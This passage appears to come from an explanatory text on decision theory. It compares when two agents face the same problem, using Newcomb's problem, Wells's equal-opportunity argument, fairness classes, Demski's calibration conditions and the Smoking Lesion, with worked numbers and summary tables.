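The table below compares four conditions for calling a later problem the same as an earlier one: the agent has the same options, the same utilities, the same prior or the same evidence. Each middle column applies one condition by itself. The last column gives the agent's choice when starting afresh, then the choice when keeping to the best policy for the whole tree. For Raiffa's urn, we assume there that orange pays nothing and that the woman, like Frieda, prefers the safe million at 9.05.

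| What happens | Same options? | Same utilities? | Same prior? | Same evidence? | Fresh start / whole tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann hears "sunny" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Leave the umbrella / leave the umbrella |
| The drug user starts | No, she can no longer avoid starting | No | Yes | Yes, apart from knowing that she has started | Carry on / stop |
| The woman draws a white ball | Yes for acts, no for prospects | Yes | Yes | No | Safe million / gamble |
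| The mother's daughter wins the toss | Yes, unless the first toss is part of the description | Yes | Yes | No | Toss again / hand over the treat |
| Omega's coin lands tails | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Refuse / pay |
| Omega's digit is even | Yes | Yes | Only if the planner's knowledge of mathematics is held fixed | No | Refuse / pay if q was above 0.01 |

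## When do two different agents face the same problem?

Decision theorists often compare agents by asking which does better in a given problem, but the comparison means little unless both agents faced that problem. The two walkers whose neighbour controls the sprinkler started from the same table, but only one of them found the sprinkler running. The longest argument about Newcomb's problem is about a similar difference.

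### Why aren't two-boxers rich?

In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells (2019) uses two players, Eva and Casey, to examine the old taunt "If two-boxers are so clever, why aren't they rich?" Eva and Casey play Newcomb's game once a month and forget each round before the next. Eva always takes only the opaque box, and Casey always takes both. If the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, Eva averages $900,000 a month and Casey averages $101,000.

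David Lewis, who favoured taking both boxes, answered the taunt in the title of his paper *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). He argued that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have the million, because it was not in the box when they chose. The predictor had left it for people who were going to choose irrationally. Lewis called this "pre-rewarding" irrationality, to avoid suggesting that the choice causes the reward.

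Lewis didn't expect this to convince one-boxers, because he couldn't construct a parallel case against them. Suppose the predictor announces that he will leave the million only for people who make whichever choice the evidential rule rejects. If the rule rejects taking one box, then taking one box almost guarantees a million, so the rule recommends it. The same happens if the rule rejects taking both. If it rejects neither, the predictor never leaves a million, but then taking both is better by $1,000, so the rule does reject taking one. Each assumption leads to a contradiction. Lewis concluded that the dispute was a standoff, and *Richness and rationality* (2018) agrees that the taunt doesn't settle it.

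In J. Dimitri Gallow's dialogue *Riches and Rationality*, the two-boxer complains that her rival had more money in front of her. She eventually proposes that we judge people by the wealth their choices create, not by the wealth they end up with. Taking both boxes always creates an extra $1,000.

Eva and Casey played by the same rules, but in a typical month Eva chose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while Casey chose between nothing and $1,000. Whether they faced the same problem depends on whether the contents of the box count as part of the problem.

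### Equal opportunity

Wells thinks the contents matter. He compares Newcomb's problem with his Bluecomb problem, in which an observer fills the opaque box for people with blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box each month and usually gets $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, takes both and usually gets $1,000. Blue is richer, but he still forgoes $1,000 every month by leaving the other box. Wells argues that if Newcomb's predictor relies on a brain scan for a property that one-boxers tend to have, Eva is rich for the same reason as Blue.

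He concludes that we can infer the richer agent chose better only if the agents had an *equal opportunity* to succeed, which requires that their circumstances did not differ systematically. Their circumstances here are Lewis's dependency hypotheses, the facts about what would follow from each choice.

Wells then constructs a game that meets this condition. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice. The player can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, which seems pointless. After the coin toss, a predictor forecasts whether she will pay, and sets a light. He turns it on if the box contains the cheque and he expects her to take it for free. He turns it off if the box contains the invoice and he expects her to pay. Otherwise he tosses another coin to decide. She can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

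If the predictor is perfect, the evidential rule gives these values once she has seen the light:

| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for the box | cheque for certain: $3,000 | one-third chance of the cheque: −$3,667 |
| Take it for free | two-thirds chance of the cheque: $2,667 | invoice for certain: −$4,000 |

Eva follows the evidential rule, so she would pay for the box whatever the light showed. Before she looks, however, she thinks the chance of a cheque is one-half whatever she does, so she values paying at −$2,000 and taking the box for free at $1,000. She therefore spends $2,000 to avoid looking, takes the box for free and loses an average of $1,000 a month. Casey follows the causal rule. She looks, takes the box for free and gains an average of $1,000. The coin gave both women the same odds, so Wells blames the evidential rule for the difference.

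Eva could do as well as Casey if she could commit to looking and then taking the box for free. Wells replies that Casey does better without any such commitment. He adds that which decision problem an agent faces depends partly on its options, so a game in which players can bind themselves is a different game. This seems right, but an agent that follows the policy that is best by its prior would also take the box for free and gain $1,000, without a binding device. The example therefore counts against combining the evidential rule with updating, rather than the evidential rule alone.

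In his reply, *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, Arif Ahmed denies that Wells has described a decision problem in which Wells's claim is true. He derives four possible problems from the example and argues that followers of the evidential rule do at least as well as followers of the causal rule in each. Ahmed has also questioned the idea of an opportunity, using cases from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt in which someone stands ready to intervene if an agent is about to choose differently, but never has to. Philosophers disagree about whether the agent could have done otherwise. Ahmed argues that anyone who excuses two-boxers because they lacked an opportunity must accept that certain opportunities exist in Frankfurt's cases.

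### Fair problems

Equal opportunity is a demanding condition, because it excludes every problem in which an agent's policy affects what she finds in front of her. A weaker condition restricts what the payoffs can depend on. Yudkowsky's distinction between problems that are fair to updating agents and problems that are fair to updateless ones suggests three classes:

- The payoff depends only on what the agent does after what it actually observes, as with Ann's umbrella.
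- The payoff can also depend on what the agent would do after other observations, as in counterfactual mugging.
- The payoff can also depend on how the agent's procedure is written.

In the first two classes, any two programs with the same policy have the same expected payoff. We can call such problems *fair*. Newcomb's problem is fair if the predictor runs the player's procedure, because any program that takes one box can then expect the million. Bluecomb is unfair because two players with the same policy can have different eye colors. Newcomb's problem with a brain scan is also unfair if two people with the same policy can get different scan results. Wells's comparison with Bluecomb is therefore more convincing for a scan than for a simulation, although he could reply that the player can't change the contents of the box in either case.

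Suppose a predictor reads each player's code and fills the opaque box unless the code exactly matches a program called C. C takes both boxes and gets $1,000. If we add a line to C that does nothing, the new program makes the same choices and gets $1,001,000. We can't judge from C's low score whether taking both boxes is a good idea. Someone could write an environment like this to penalise any given program, so no program can do best in all such environments.

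Some cases penalise a particular decision procedure less openly. In Procreation, a woman is deciding whether to have children, which would make her miserable. Her father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If she follows it too, the same function produces both choices. Refusing would mean that she was never born, so she has children and is miserable. A woman who follows the causal rule can refuse and still exist, because her father used a different theory. The case penalises functional decision theory specifically, because it stipulates that the father followed that theory. If each father instead follows his daughter's theory, women who follow the causal rule are never born.

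Stopping at the second class is harder to justify. Cole Wyeth asks in *Action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory* why we should let an environment depend on an agent's policy but not on its program. A designer who expects an inspector to switch off long programs should write a short one. Considering only fair problems makes sense for comparing ways of choosing, but not for building a machine that will face such inspectors.

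### Putting a procedure into a problem

Fairness restricts the payoffs but not the beliefs that we give the agent. Abram Demski, who wrote *Embedded Agency* with Garrabrant, addresses those beliefs in *Coherent Care* (2026). He starts with a *decision point*, which consists of an agent's beliefs and preferences at one moment and the actions then available. Many philosophers would call this a decision problem. For Demski, a decision procedure takes a decision point and returns an action, while a decision problem D takes a whole procedure and returns what happens:

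D(decision procedure) = (utility, world)

The "world" is a record of events, and chance can affect the result. D can run the procedure on several decision points, including some that describe events that never happen. D can't read the procedure's source code, so the case in which a predictor singles out C isn't a decision problem in this sense.

With this definition, we can put a procedure into a problem and work out whether it fits. Demski's example of a bad fit is the *Smoking Lesion*, which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) discuss alongside Newcomb's problem in *Functional Decision Theory*. Smoking doesn't cause cancer in this problem, but a genetic lesion tends to cause both, and the agent would enjoy smoking whether or not she has the lesion. Everitt and colleagues' parasite problem has the same structure, so we can reuse its numbers, with smoking worth 1 and the lesion −10. Overall, 20 per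 cent of people have the lesion, compared with 33 per cent of smokers and 8 per cent of non-smokers.

Given these beliefs, the causal procedure returns "smoke". It gets the same beliefs whether or not a person has the lesion, so if everyone uses it, everyone smokes, and 20 per cent of smokers have the lesion rather than the believed 33 per cent. If everyone uses the evidential procedure, it returns "don't smoke", and 20 per cent of non-smokers have the lesion rather than the believed 8 per cent. In both cases, the procedure's output makes the beliefs false. Demski calls a problem *calibrated* for a procedure when the beliefs match what happens. To him, it seems unfair to describe a problem wrongly to an agent and then blame the agent for a bad answer.

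We can repair the story by having the lesion cause something the agent notices. Suppose 80 per cent of people with the lesion have a craving, compared with 40 per cent of everyone else, and smoking is worth 1 with a craving and −1 without. The causal and evidential rules now both recommend smoking only when there is a craving. The lesion is again present in 33 per cent of smokers and 8 per cent of non-smokers, but the two rules no longer disagree, as with a noticed urge to pet kittens.

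### Two kinds of calibration

Demski gives two definitions of calibration. *Observation calibration* applies to agents that act on their current observation alone, without memory. If the procedure receives beliefs Pₛ with an observation o, then for every proposition x

Pₛ(x) = P(x | o)

where P is the true probability when this procedure is in the problem. The agent's estimates of utility must be accurate too. The condition doesn't apply to observations that have probability zero.

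The transparent version of Newcomb's problem meets this condition if the predictor asks what the player would do on seeing a full box. A player who would take only the large box sees a full box, and it is full. If the predictor is perfect, a player who would take both never sees a full box, so the condition doesn't restrict what she would believe if she did. We don't need this exception for impossible observations if the predictor makes mistakes. If he is wrong one time in a hundred, the two-boxer sometimes sees a full box, and it is full. She averages $11,000, while a player who takes only the large box when it is full, and both boxes when it is empty, averages $990,010.

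Observation calibration brings back the evidential rule's problem of dividing by zero, since a calibrated agent gives probability zero to actions it will never take. One solution is to give every action a small chance of happening by accident. Another is to require calibration for probabilities conditional on actions, but not for the probabilities of the actions themselves. Demski also considers an agent that never selects an action it gives probability zero, but objects that whoever supplies the agent's beliefs could then force it to do anything.

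*Subjective-state calibration* compares an agent's beliefs with every run in which the procedure receives them, including runs where it receives them only inside a prediction. If s is the full set of beliefs, the condition is

Pₛ(x) = P(x | s occurs)

The transparent problem now fails for the two-boxer. When the predictor simulates her, her procedure receives the belief that the box is full, although it will be empty. Demski fixes this by replacing the belief with "I see what appears to be a full box", so that the two-boxer has to consider whether she is only part of a prediction.

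This changes what the causal rule recommends. Suppose she assigns probability r to being in the prediction, cares about the real payoff, and expects to take one box on the other occasion. In the prediction, taking one box rather than both gains her $999,000, because the predictor then fills the large box. In front of the real boxes, it costs her $1,000. So taking one box is better if r is above 0.001. Wyeth would take one box in the original Newcomb's problem because he thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that he is in a simulation. He would take both if he knew he wasn't in one.

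Subjective-state calibration requires a rule for dividing probability among several calls in the same run, the question Piccione and Rubinstein left open for the absentminded driver. Demski considers this a disadvantage. The condition is also sensitive to simulations that have no effect. Suppose a neighbour simulates Ann hearing a "sunny" forecast on every rainy day and throws away the result. Her beliefs on hearing "sunny" now occur on all rainy days and on 70 per cent of dry ones, so calibration requires her to put the chance of rain at 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.49) = 0.38 instead of 0.08. She would then take the umbrella, although leaving it at home after a sunny forecast is still her best policy. She can avoid this mistake only by allowing for the possibility that she is in the simulation. The simulation makes no difference under observation calibration.

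Demski also argues that observation calibration is probably more general. He uses *superconditioning*, which treats a change of belief as ordinary conditioning in a larger set of possibilities, to interpret essentially every problem that meets the second condition as one that meets observation calibration. The reverse seems to require limits on what predictors can do, although he isn't certain of this. If we accept observation calibration and judge procedures by their average utility, updateless choice is optimal. An updateless agent takes one box in the transparent problem and pays in counterfactual mugging.

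### The missing prior

Demski admits that this result has a drawback. Each observation-calibrated problem has an optimal updateless procedure, but no single procedure is optimal for all of them. A procedure needs a prior to find the best policy, but the decision point contains only the agent's current beliefs.

Suppose Omega is certain to exist in one problem. In another, the world has a 10 per cent chance of containing Omega and a 90 per cent chance of containing only No-mega, which pays $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. In both problems, an agent who meets Omega and hears "tails" is certain of the same facts. Paying is the better policy in the first problem, but refusing is better in the second, where paying is worth 0.1 × $4,950 = $495 and refusing is worth 0.9 × $10,000 = $9,000. A procedure that receives only the agent's present beliefs returns the same action in both problems,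 so it gets one of them wrong.

The causal and evidential rules don't need this extra information, although the causal rule does need to know what causes what. Demski thinks needing it is a minor drawback for agents that come with a prior, as AIXI does, but a bigger one when an agent may acquire concepts it didn't have before. One possible solution is to include the prior in the decision point alongside the current beliefs. He connects this with what he calls *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which would allow some changes to the probabilities without updating fully on the evidence.

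### Agents who don't fully know themselves

Lewis had already argued against a requirement like calibration. He accepted that a fully rational agent who knew herself couldn't face a Newcomb problem. But in a passage that Demski quotes, he asked, "May we not ask what choice would be rational for the partly rational agent"? *Why Ain'cha Rich?* makes the related point that someone who is still deliberating isn't yet sure what she will do, so she must be uncertain about her beliefs, her utilities or the standard of rationality she will follow. If Lewis is right, a theory that applied only to agents with complete self-knowledge wouldn't apply to anyone who is still deliberating.

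Demski replies that engineers don't put flaws into a design on purpose, and that even an agent that can't inspect its own procedure should learn from experience how it behaves. He agrees that calibration is unrealistic, but would give it up only in exchange for guarantees about what an agent can learn.

A smoker who has read the statistics and doesn't know why she wants a cigarette can reasonably ask Lewis's question. We can advise her without assuming that she has always followed our theory. But we can't use her case to judge how well the causal procedure performs, because the statistics come from people who don't all use it.

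In *A critique of functional decision theory*, William MacAskill (2019) instead separates the question of which act is right from the question of what sort of person to be. He argues that defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right act even if the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. Two-boxers defend their choice by a standard that takes the agent's circumstances as given, including any mistakes that led to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this standard *conditional rationality*.

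Wyeth distinguishes three subjects. *Action theory* is about which act is best, *policy theory* is about which policy is best when the environment may respond to the policy, and *agent theory* is about what would be best to build. The best thing to build need not be intelligent. For example, he suggests it might be a boat if a flood is coming.

Demski thinks these questions can't be kept so far apart. He regards an agent as a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, like the parts of an animal's body, so good advice shouldn't set some of its decisions against others. But he allows for someone who refuses to pay Omega because she cares only about the world she is actually in. In his sketch, how the coin landed is then part of her uncertainty about what to value. He says the details aren't worked out.

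### Which comparisons survive

The three conditions allow different comparisons:

| Comparison | Equal opportunity | Same payoff for the same policy | Observation calibration for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva and Casey in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor runs their procedures | No | Yes | Yes, if each has accurate beliefs about the million |
| One-boxer and two-boxer in the transparent version | No | Yes | Yes |
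| Eva and Casey in Wells's game with the light | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blue and Green in Bluecomb | No | No | No, their eyes put them in two problems |
| Smokers and non-smokers in the original Smoking Lesion | No | Yes | No |
| C and its longer copy | No | No | No, the predictor reads the code |

In action theory, we can compare Casey's two choices with the contents of the boxes held fixed, and taking both earns $1,000 more. In policy theory, we can also compare Eva's earnings with Casey's, because the predictor's response is part of what we are evaluating. In agent theory, we can also compare C with its longer copy, and a designer who expects to meet that predictor has a good reason to add the useless line.

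*Embedded vs. External Decision Problems* distinguishes the *embedded view*, in which an agent's knowledge of its own procedure is also evidence about the world, from the *external view*, in which someone uses a decision theory to evaluate agents who needn't follow it. The original Smoking Lesion is inconsistent if everyone in it follows the evidential rule, but an analyst who uses that rule can still study a population that smokes out of habit. With the numbers above, smokers average 1 − 3.33 = −2.33 and non-smokers average −0.77. An analyst who uses the causal rule can study the same people and find that each would be better off by 1 if she smoked. Neither calculation measures how well the analyst's own procedure would do, because a population that followed either procedure would not have produced those statistics.
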